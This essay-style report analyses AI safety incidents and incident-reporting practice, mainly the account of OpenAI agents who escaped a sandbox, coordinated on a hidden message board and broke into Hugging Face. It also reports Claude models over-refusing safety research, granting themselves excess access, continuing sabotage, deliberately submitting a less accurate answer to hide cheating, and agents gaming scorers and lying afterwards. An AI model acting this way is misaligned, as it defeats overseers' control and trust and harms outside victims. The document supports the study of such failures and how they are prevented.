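The final check is held-out monitoring, whose results are never used directly for training. It includes monitoring during training, alignment audits and monitoring of the deployed model. When it reveals a fault, Anthropic builds a simple, fixed test that reproduces it, and developers try repairs against that test. The training data for the repair come from a source separate from both the monitoring and the test. If the fault also disappears from the held-out monitoring, the repair has worked in situations that were in neither the training data nor the test.

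For example, a Claude model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the problem to an imbalance in the training data that made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Anthropic confirmed that those features affected the refusal rate, then corrected the imbalance without training on any safety-research requests.

Anthropic doesn't investigate every fault so thoroughly. If a model refuses the wrong requests for a simple reason, new examples of the correct behaviour may be enough, and if it exploits a loophole in a training task, developers should close the loophole. Anthropic has deliberately left some behaviours, such as whistleblowing, uncorrected because it hasn't done enough work on their causes. This leaves known faults in the model, but developers can still see them.

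Early users of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic saw it give itself more access than it should have and take destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and deliberately made them unlike its evaluations. Penalising what a monitor sees can teach a model to conceal it, so these tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, since that reward might have encouraged the model to misbehave in less visible ways. Some tasks began after the misbehaviour had already happened, and the model had to learn to admit it.

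The separation wasn't perfect. A technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, and Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected how the model reasons. The held-out results also influence training indirectly, because developers use them to decide what to repair. If developers do this for every new model and keep whatever changes make the monitors report less, they will gradually select for faults the monitors miss, just as repeated inspections leave behind the faults they can't find.

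### A failure that nobody was training against

An improvement is more convincing if developers weren't aiming for it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during security exercises. One problem Anthropic identified was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The company built 12 simulated scenarios to measure this and ran each five times per model, with scores from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

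Most of Anthropic's older models averaged between about 4.5 and 6, while the two newest, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged under 2. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained them, so it probably had not simply trained them to pass this kind of test. It also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning in these scenarios.

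Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause. It also chose scenarios that had elicited biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other models, so any model not used to choose them may look better by comparison.

The rate of mild biased reasoning during training was a poor guide to how bad the severe cases would be. About 2.7% of Opus 5's episodes contained a mild case, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, at both the start and the end of reinforcement learning. Over the same period, its average score in the severe scenarios improved from about 4.4 to 1.7. In Mythos 5, mild cases fell from 3.4% to 2.0% of episodes, but that model was responsible for the incident that worried Anthropic most. The mild and severe cases look like versions of one fault and may still share a cause.

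### What can a held-out test establish?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested ways to reduce ten kinds of AI failure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Each team of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to find a training method that would reduce one of these failures in a small model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

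The agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) without seeing the questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of one gap and none of the other would score zero, while a method that closed 40% of both would score 40%. An ordinary average would rate the two methods equally, even though the first might have trained the model for only one test.

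For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and for almost every failure they reduced misbehaviour in Petri, an automated audit that holds open-ended conversations with a model. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which fits what Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained on near copies of a test.

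These checks make it unlikely that the models had merely learned the benchmarks. They are weaker evidence that the training removed the causes, because a hidden benchmark for deception still measures only whether a model deceives during a test. Suppose a model deceives people whenever it expects deception to be rewarded, and training teaches it that graders reward honesty. It could pass the known benchmarks, the hidden one and the audit, and still deceive when it thought nobody was grading it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could bring a suppressed behaviour back.

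A more direct test would start with a model whose fault has a known cause, such as Hacker-Opus. Researchers could show the agents only its minor cheating, ask them to fix that behavior, and then check whether the model still attacked simulated companies. If the attacks stopped too, the fix would probably have removed the cause of both.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 produced a model with an alignment score of 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated, a sensible precaution after the experience of OpenAI and Apollo. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score itself, so Petri no longer provided an independent check.

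*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI-run safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then trust a repair that had failed. Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by choosing failures that are relatively easy to measure. They acknowledge that their method has nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. Some failures may lack one because they seemed too minor to measure in weaker models, though they could become dangerous in stronger ones.

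## What do AI failures up to 2026 show about frequency, severity and warning?

Visible failures have not become steadily rarer as AI models have become more capable. Some kinds have almost disappeared from one model to the next, while others have increased. Two tests can also rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Smaller failures preceded the best-documented serious incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI staff noticed several of these failures at the time, but the people in charge of incident response did not recognize their significance.

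### A better-behaved model that carries more risk

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. In its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. But it also thought that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

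The judgements are compatible because expected harm can rise while the failure rate falls, if people rely on a model more or each failure does more damage. Users may also find a more capable model's methods harder to follow. Anthropic's staff had already begun to give Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and to check on it less often.

In its separate risk report, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the model's development. It did not think these errors created significant risks at this level of capability, but it said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

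Some failures became much rarer. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview failed a test of destructive behaviour 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for Claude Opus 4.5. A rate of 0.8% is one failure in 125 attempts, so it is based on only a handful of failures unless the test was very large. The drop from 25% is still too big to be luck in any test of reasonable size.

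Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during training. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get round network restrictions to download something that would shortcut its task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes.

Attempts to hide misconduct were rarer still, at fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, and involved earlier versions of the model. In one case, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method it knew was forbidden, then reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate. Counting every misstep equally would give this episode the same weight as a careless deletion.

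On one test, however, a late version of Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the models transcripts in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research in small ways, and let them continue. Mythos Preview carried on with the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When the models carried on, Mythos Preview's actions failed to match its written reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

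If the 65% applies to the late version, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and misrepresented it in about 4.6% of these tests, roughly 30 times as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic's test of destructive behaviour showed roughly a 30-fold improvement, though over the older Opus 4.5. A developer that tracked only one of these results would badly misjudge how the models had changed.

Anthropic judged the next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5, released in June, to be slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and about as aligned as Opus 4.8. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Anthropic's analysis indicated that the model's internal activity represented these actions as transgressions while it was taking them.

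### Opposite results for the same two models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, are the clearest example of two tests with conflicting results. OpenAI said that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get round controls in realistic browsing and office tasks.

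The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the reverse in a different test. In a fully simulated environment, it checked whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for, on victims outside the scope of the task. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

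Both results can be correct. A model may keep to a clearly stated target but still take a forbidden route when it can't find a permitted one. AISI's rate also depends on skill, because it counts only completed attacks. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and Sol completed 21% of its attempts and Astra 97%, their rates would be almost exactly those AISI found, even though both were equally likely to attempt it.

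Anyone using the rate to judge whether training has made a model better behaved needs to know whether the increase comes from willingness or skill, though the difference matters little to a potential victim. To separate the two, testers would have to count failed attempts as well as completed ones. In a factory, this would mean recording every worker who reached past a machine guard, whether or not the blade was moving.

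In another set of tests, AISI counted how often models tried to cheat, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit having tried.

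METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found cheating in a review of models from February and March 2026. It occurred in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings. A developer who looked only at failed tasks would have missed all of these cases.

| What the rate counts | Rates | What it is a share of |
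|---|---|---|
| Destructive behaviour | Opus 4.5: 25%; Mythos Preview: 0.8% | Attempts at one Anthropic test |
| Carrying on with sabotage | Opus 4.6: 3%; Mythos Preview: 7% | Test transcripts in which sabotage had already begun |
| Trying to get round network restrictions | Mythos Preview: 0.05% | Training episodes |
| Going beyond the authorised target | Sol: 48%; Astra: 0% | OpenAI's own test |
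| Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | Sol: 6.3%; Astra: 29.2% | Simulated AISI runs |
| Trying to cheat | Mythos Preview: 7.8%; Sol: 12.6% | AISI's cybersecurity runs |

These rates don't estimate how often customers will encounter the failure. Ordinary users rarely give a model a half-finished act of sabotage to continue. In the supply-chain test, AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, to see what the model would do without them.

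Even the smallest rate in the table can matter if there are enough episodes. In a training run of 10 million episodes, a rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 attempts to get past the network restrictions. Those attempts could teach an investigator a lot, but the model might also learn from any that earned a reward.

Even if OpenAI ran its target test 100 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Some rates also cover only failures that a model reveals in writing. For example, OpenAI's measure of "metagaming", or reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored, includes only what Astra writes in its chain of thought (OpenAI, 2026). A model would therefore get a better score if it thought about its grader without writing it down.

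### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report on it in August 2026, and METR published an independent investigation the same day. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

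METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

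An incident log could record the break-in as one failure or as 700. The usual way of turning a failure rate into an expected number of failures works well enough if failures are independent, but the agents' failures were not. One agent set up the main message board, and others joined when they found it. Of the 533 agents that METR classed as active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part in it.

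Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting an attack. If they can't communicate, the developer should expect about one lone attacker. If the first attacker can recruit hundreds of others, there is a 63% chance of an attack by hundreds of agents. Each agent is equally likely to start an attack in both cases, so a test of isolated agents would miss most of the difference in severity.

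### What people knew before the break-in

A list of earlier failures can make a disaster look predictable even if nobody could have known about them before it happened. The table therefore gives two dates for each event. Most of the OpenAI dates come from the company's report. The dates for the break-ins by Anthropic's models come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

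| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When its developer or the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview gets round network restrictions in training | Before 7 April | Anthropic published it on 7 April |
| An OpenAI agent writes a file to the software store for the first time | 20 April | OpenAI published it on 26 August |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
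| An OpenAI agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | 12 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board around 26 May |
| An OpenAI agent uses an exposed credential to search Hugging Face | 13 May | OpenAI published it on 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through the software store | By 26 May | The same team saw forbidden internet access around 26 May |
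| OpenAI's agents gain administrator access to the store | 26 June | An alert led staff to the message board on 27 June; they found the administrator access on 5 July |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet again after repairs | 8 July | OpenAI traced it after an alert on 19 July |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July |
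| OpenAI's agents break into OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | An alert reached OpenAI the same day |

OpenAI had at least three warnings before 11 July. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access. The second came on 27 June, when a security tool detected suspicious activity that responders traced to ExploitGym agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided not to stop the test.

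The third warning was hard to miss because the agents used the software store so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline, removed the credential the agents had shared, blocked the routes they had used and told the store's maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

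These were sensible repairs to the software, but they did not change the agents. Less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents found another way to the internet. OpenAI says these agents had been trained while the earlier message board and internet route were available. By the evening of 8 July, they had also built a new message board. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the first board.

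On 5 July, engineers who score precursors to nuclear accidents would also have asked what else had to fail for the agents to harm somebody outside the company. Agents had reached the internet in May, so the remaining barriers were already in doubt. The engineers could not have calculated a precise probability, because nobody had reliable failure rates for barriers under this kind of attack. But even a rough estimate would have been a reason to leave the tests off for longer.

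OpenAI could not have used every event in the table as a warning. An agent's search of Hugging Face on 13 May now looks like the most specific one. The agent needed a missing file, guessed that the site might have it and used a credential that a user had accidentally made public. In July, other agents made much the same guess about their own tasks. But OpenAI's report does not indicate that anyone noticed the May search at the time, and OpenAI could not have responded to it if it went unnoticed in a very large training log.

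The warnings available to outsiders were less specific. In April, Anthropic reported that a model in training sometimes broke through network restrictions to find a shortcut, a small version of what happened in July. Also in April, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urged policymakers to ask what a capable model would do with a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits, all of which the ExploitGym agents had.

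The break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations were much more like the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of them more than two weeks after that attack. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. Events like these could warn the whole industry only if other developers heard about them in time. Similarly, another airline's near miss could have warned the crew of TWA Flight 514 if they had heard about it.

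### Why the agents did it

OpenAI and METR agree that impossible tasks were an important cause. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (about 22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that an even larger share of its tasks, 30% to 40%, can't be solved through the specified weakness. Models may have "solved" some of these by another route. METR believes that OpenAI's version of the test did not check which weakness an agent had used. If so, some recorded successes were probably undetected failures.

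Persistence made the problem worse. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working for a long time, and it gave some agents a much higher limit on reasoning than its customers get. Agents that could work longer were more likely to join the message board. An agent that gave up after an hour would have failed the task without causing harm.

Training had also rewarded small versions of the same behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by observing its outputs. It found a way to read the program, submitted a copy and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. It took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time from there. Nobody had intended the task to be impossible within the agent's limits, but the agent was still rewarded for breaking out of them.

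OpenAI later searched its training records for similar episodes. Over one training run for the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they were not supposed to use. Cheating also rose over the runs that contributed to the incident. OpenAI measured the increase in these warning signs only after the break-in. In Bostrom's story, by contrast, failures become rarer as the AI becomes more capable.

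The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents would have been misleading even if staff had watched it. It stayed about the same over the training run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. The table shows how this can happen, using invented numbers.

| Unauthorised messages per 100,000 episodes | Early in training | Late in training |
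|---|---|---|
| Harmless notes | 99 | 80 |
| Notes that share forbidden data | 1 | 20 |
| All messages | 100 | 100 |

A developer that tracked only the total would see no change and miss the 20-fold increase in the second row. Industrial safety managers have the same problem when they count sprained ankles and gas leaks together, but they usually know in advance that a leak is more dangerous. OpenAI had to recognise that a note left in a software store could be the start of a collective attack.

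According to OpenAI, the agents' immediate aim was to find solutions to their tasks. METR, which examined about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They did not submit those answers because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

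As far as METR could tell, the scorer had no check against minor cheating, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. But they believed there was a check and looked for ways to defeat it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. This is an example of an adaptive hazard, because the agents responded to a defence they expected against minor cheating by doing something much worse.

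If the agents had expected no check, they would probably have submitted the answers, and OpenAI would have recorded them as impressive successes. It would have been safer to remove the impossible tasks, or to reward agents for reporting that they could not complete them.

METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. METR warns that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and that the investigators might not have noticed if it had lied. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, and the evidence on that comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge the incident.

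### Did the pyramid work?

On one reading, the small incidents did give warning of the large one, as the incident pyramid predicts, but nobody was counting them. The agents in May and July faced tasks they could not complete with the tools they had. They responded in similar ways, by searching for another route, asking other agents for help and using credentials that did not belong to them. The small events and the large one belonged to the same scenario, and Hale expects small accidents to be informative about large ones when that is true.

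The early failures were also clumsy, as Goertzel would expect. The agents set off a security alert, crashed the software store and left thousands of messages where investigators could read them. Common Dreams quotes Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calling the break-in "a quintessential warning shot". On this reading, several less noticeable warnings came before it.

The base of the pyramid may be very wide. According to Mother Jones, Axios reported in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. Most of these were reportedly not public and not known to have caused tangible harm. By then, OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of unexpected behaviour, in which models covered up mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the open internet. It had also disclosed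 that its agents had interacted with US government websites in ways it had not expected, but did not consider this a breach.

A Heinrich ratio calculated by dividing tens of thousands of incidents by a few break-ins would mean very little. The frequency of incidents depends on the number of episodes, since 30,000 incidents would be a rate of 0.01% in 300 million episodes but 1% in 3 million. The total also depends on how hard the companies looked and what they counted as a bypass. A more thorough search next year could double it even if the models had improved.

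The other reading is that these incidents mostly reveal faults in the tests. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to people saying the models had gone "rogue". She argued that the word leads to groupthink, because many people can't tell autonomy from a faulty reward function when a system is working on a task "it was directed and given access to do". She added that few people understand the limitations of sandboxes.

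Her objection is useful because it directs attention to causes engineers can fix, such as impossible tasks and badly designed rewards. These agents pursued their assignments obsessively, whereas "rogue" suggests that they had abandoned them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously.

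But the agents did not have permission for what they did. Their instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. METR later found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Khlaaf was writing a month before these findings came out. A faulty reward may explain why the agents behaved this way, but they were still acting outside their assignment.

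OpenAI offers stronger evidence that the test conditions mattered. In preliminary experiments designed after the incident, it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers use, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold. This suggests that a customer would have been much less likely to see such an attack, but the models may still have had the underlying disposition, because instructions can suppress a behaviour without removing its cause.

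An incident in AISI's tests shows how hard it is to separate a model's faults from those of its test. AISI gave agents a simulated network to attack and live internet access to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The worst was an attempt to plant harmful code in open-source software. According to OpenAI, AISI thinks these actions may have happened partly because it had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

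Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI had tested several models. This suggests that the unclear instructions were not the whole explanation, because if they were, the models should have behaved in roughly the same way. The comparison would be more convincing with the number of runs for each model, since a model that did most of the runs would also account for most of the actions.

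The two readings are partly compatible, because test faults that occur during training can become faults in the model. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. A developer who blames a break-out on a badly designed exercise may be right, but the model may still be slightly more likely to break out of the next one. The first reading therefore seems better supported for failures like those at Hugging Face, where an agent openly does whatever seems likely to complete its task.

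The second reading is right about hidden aims. METR found that the agents discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning. At least 20% showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small test forgeries. In the cases METR saw, though, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. A model concealing a long-term aim from people would have had good reason to stay off the message board, so the record of these incidents would look the same whether or not such a model existed.

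METR has proposed questions that could help settle how much the incidents have in common. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the causes, and whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. The last question matters most to anyone using the Hugging Face attack as a warning of something worse, but METR's investigation of the attack did not cover it.

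## What should an AI developer's incident programme record?

An AI developer should record every event in which a model broke or nearly broke the limits set for it, even if nobody was hurt. It should also estimate how many similar events its monitors missed. Most current laws require much less and mainly cover harm that has already happened. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet their threshold for a mandatory report.

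### What developers must report

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident" but not of a near miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the outcomes that qualify: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

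California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes slightly further. Three of its four categories of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that its developer no longer controls. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A developer must report such deception even if no harm follows, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition. Its threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

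At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency-services office, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this to the law's focus on death, injury and catastrophe, and to its exclusion of safety evaluations. But that exclusion applies only to the deception category and only to tests meant to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack. The requirement that catastrophic risk must have increased was probably the greater obstacle.

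California may soon lower its threshold for reporting incidents. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the experts he consulted published proposals to expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*), but legislators would have to pass them. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53.

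The US federal government began asking for more in October. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for developers who train or test AI agents.

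National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the agencies' definitions. In a "control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. A "control near-miss" stops short of this but poses a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Neither definition requires harm to an outsider. By these definitions, OpenAI's agents had probably caused a control incident by late May, when they reached the internet, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

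| Rule | Events covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm that has occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Serious harm, and some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
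| US federal practices | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary |

The federal definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. That exclusion makes sense for studying why models misbehave on their own. A developer should still record both kinds of action, because an agent that follows hidden instructions may get past the same weak barrier as one that misbehaves on its own.

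### What to write down

Suppose an agent is practising office purchases on a copy of a supplier's website. The copy fails to load, so the agent finds the real website and orders 400 laptops. The order fails because the test payment card has expired. Hoefer describes a similar incident at Anthropic. When a practice form failed to load, a model found the real one on a US State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two months. The department processed none of them.

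A useful record of the laptop order might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 50,000 purchasing tasks that quarter, 2,000 of them on machines that could reach the internet |
| Actual harm | None |
| Potential severity | A loss of about £300,000, if the card had been valid |
| Barriers that failed | The network block, which staff had set up wrongly, and the instruction to use only the practice site |
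| Barriers that held | None; the expired card was luck |
| How staff found out | The supplier complained 40 days later, and the monitor had raised no alert |
| Later training | None against this behaviour so far |
| Held-out monitoring | Two similar attempts in the same quarter |
| Monitor's detection rate | 20% on planted cases of this kind |

Dividing by all 50,000 tasks would make this event look rarer than it was. The agent could not have reached the real website in 48,000 of them, so the relevant rate is 1 in 2,000, which is 25 times as high. If the developer gives every agent internet access next year, the higher rate will better predict how often such events happen.

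Developers also have to decide what counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because the same failure can recur many times or affect many people. Anthropic's visa applications could count as one incident or 20. The simplest solution is to record the number of actions, the number of separate runs in which they occurred, and any shared cause. Analysts can then count incidents in whichever way suits their question.

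The programme should record potential severity separately from actual harm, as a factory should, because a falling spanner that hits nobody can matter more than a sprained ankle. The reviewer should write down what change in circumstances the estimate assumes, in this case a valid card, so that colleagues can challenge it.

Engineers can judge how close an event came to disaster only if they also know which barriers were left. The federal practices recommend keeping logs of rejected actions, such as a blocked attempt to open a network connection. These logs are useful even though the actions were blocked, because they show which barriers agents are testing and how often each one holds.

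Investigators should not rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that models trained by reinforcement learning have incentives to mislead people who investigate incidents, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. The federal practices recommend keeping logs that agents can't alter, having people verify the key facts, and cross-checking with models from a different family. For the laptop order, the supplier's log would be better evidence than anything the agent wrote.

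A record of how staff found out about each event shows what their monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Incidents can also go unnoticed for months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July and that the company took 72 days to detect it.

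Legal deadlines do little to shorten such delays. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe (Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026)). A company that looks less carefully for incidents will therefore meet the deadline more easily. The record should include the dates when the event occurred, when staff detected it, and when they reported it.

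Slow detection can also make events seem to be falling when they aren't. Suppose ten events happen every month, and staff find half of them within a month and the rest over the next two months. A chart of events by the date they happened will show at most about five for the latest month, even though ten happened. To correct for this, analysts need to know how long earlier events took to find.

If developers train the model against the behaviour, they should record when they did so and which examples they used, so that later analysts know which drops in the count to distrust. They should also keep results from held-out monitoring separate from the ordinary count. The federal practices also recommend "training-safe recovery", which means that recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make future misconduct harder to detect.

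### When luck looks like safety

The entry for barriers that held is the easiest to get wrong. A manager who reads that the laptop order failed may conclude that the company's safeguards worked, when the order failed only because a card happened to have expired.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this mistake in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people to read about an uncrewed space mission and judge its manager. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or avoided failure by luck. People judged the lucky manager much like the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

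In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep driving when bad weather might damage it. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to a risk feeling smaller after people survive it, even when they have no reason to think the odds have changed.

Harmless break-outs can be somewhat reassuring if the odds of harm are unknown. Suppose a developer thinks a certain kind of break-out has either a 10% or a 40% chance of causing serious harm, and considers both figures equally likely. After three harmless break-outs, the lower figure has a 77% chance of being right, because three harmless break-outs are much more likely at 10% (0.73) than at 40% (0.22). But each break-out also shows that the containment can fail. If the developer expected one break-out a decade and saw three in a year,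 the overall danger is probably much greater than it had thought, even at the lower figure.

The wording of a record can affect how people respond to it. In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon distinguished disasters that did not happen from disasters that almost happened. People tended to take more risk after a near miss that looked like a disaster that did not happen, but reminding them how close it had come could reverse this. An incident report might therefore begin with "the agent could have spent £300,000" instead of "no loss occurred". A more practical safeguard, from the federal practices, is to replay the agent's actions against the strengthened controls before restarting. If only an expired card stopped the order, the replay should show whether the repaired network block would have stopped it too.

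### How many events did nobody find?

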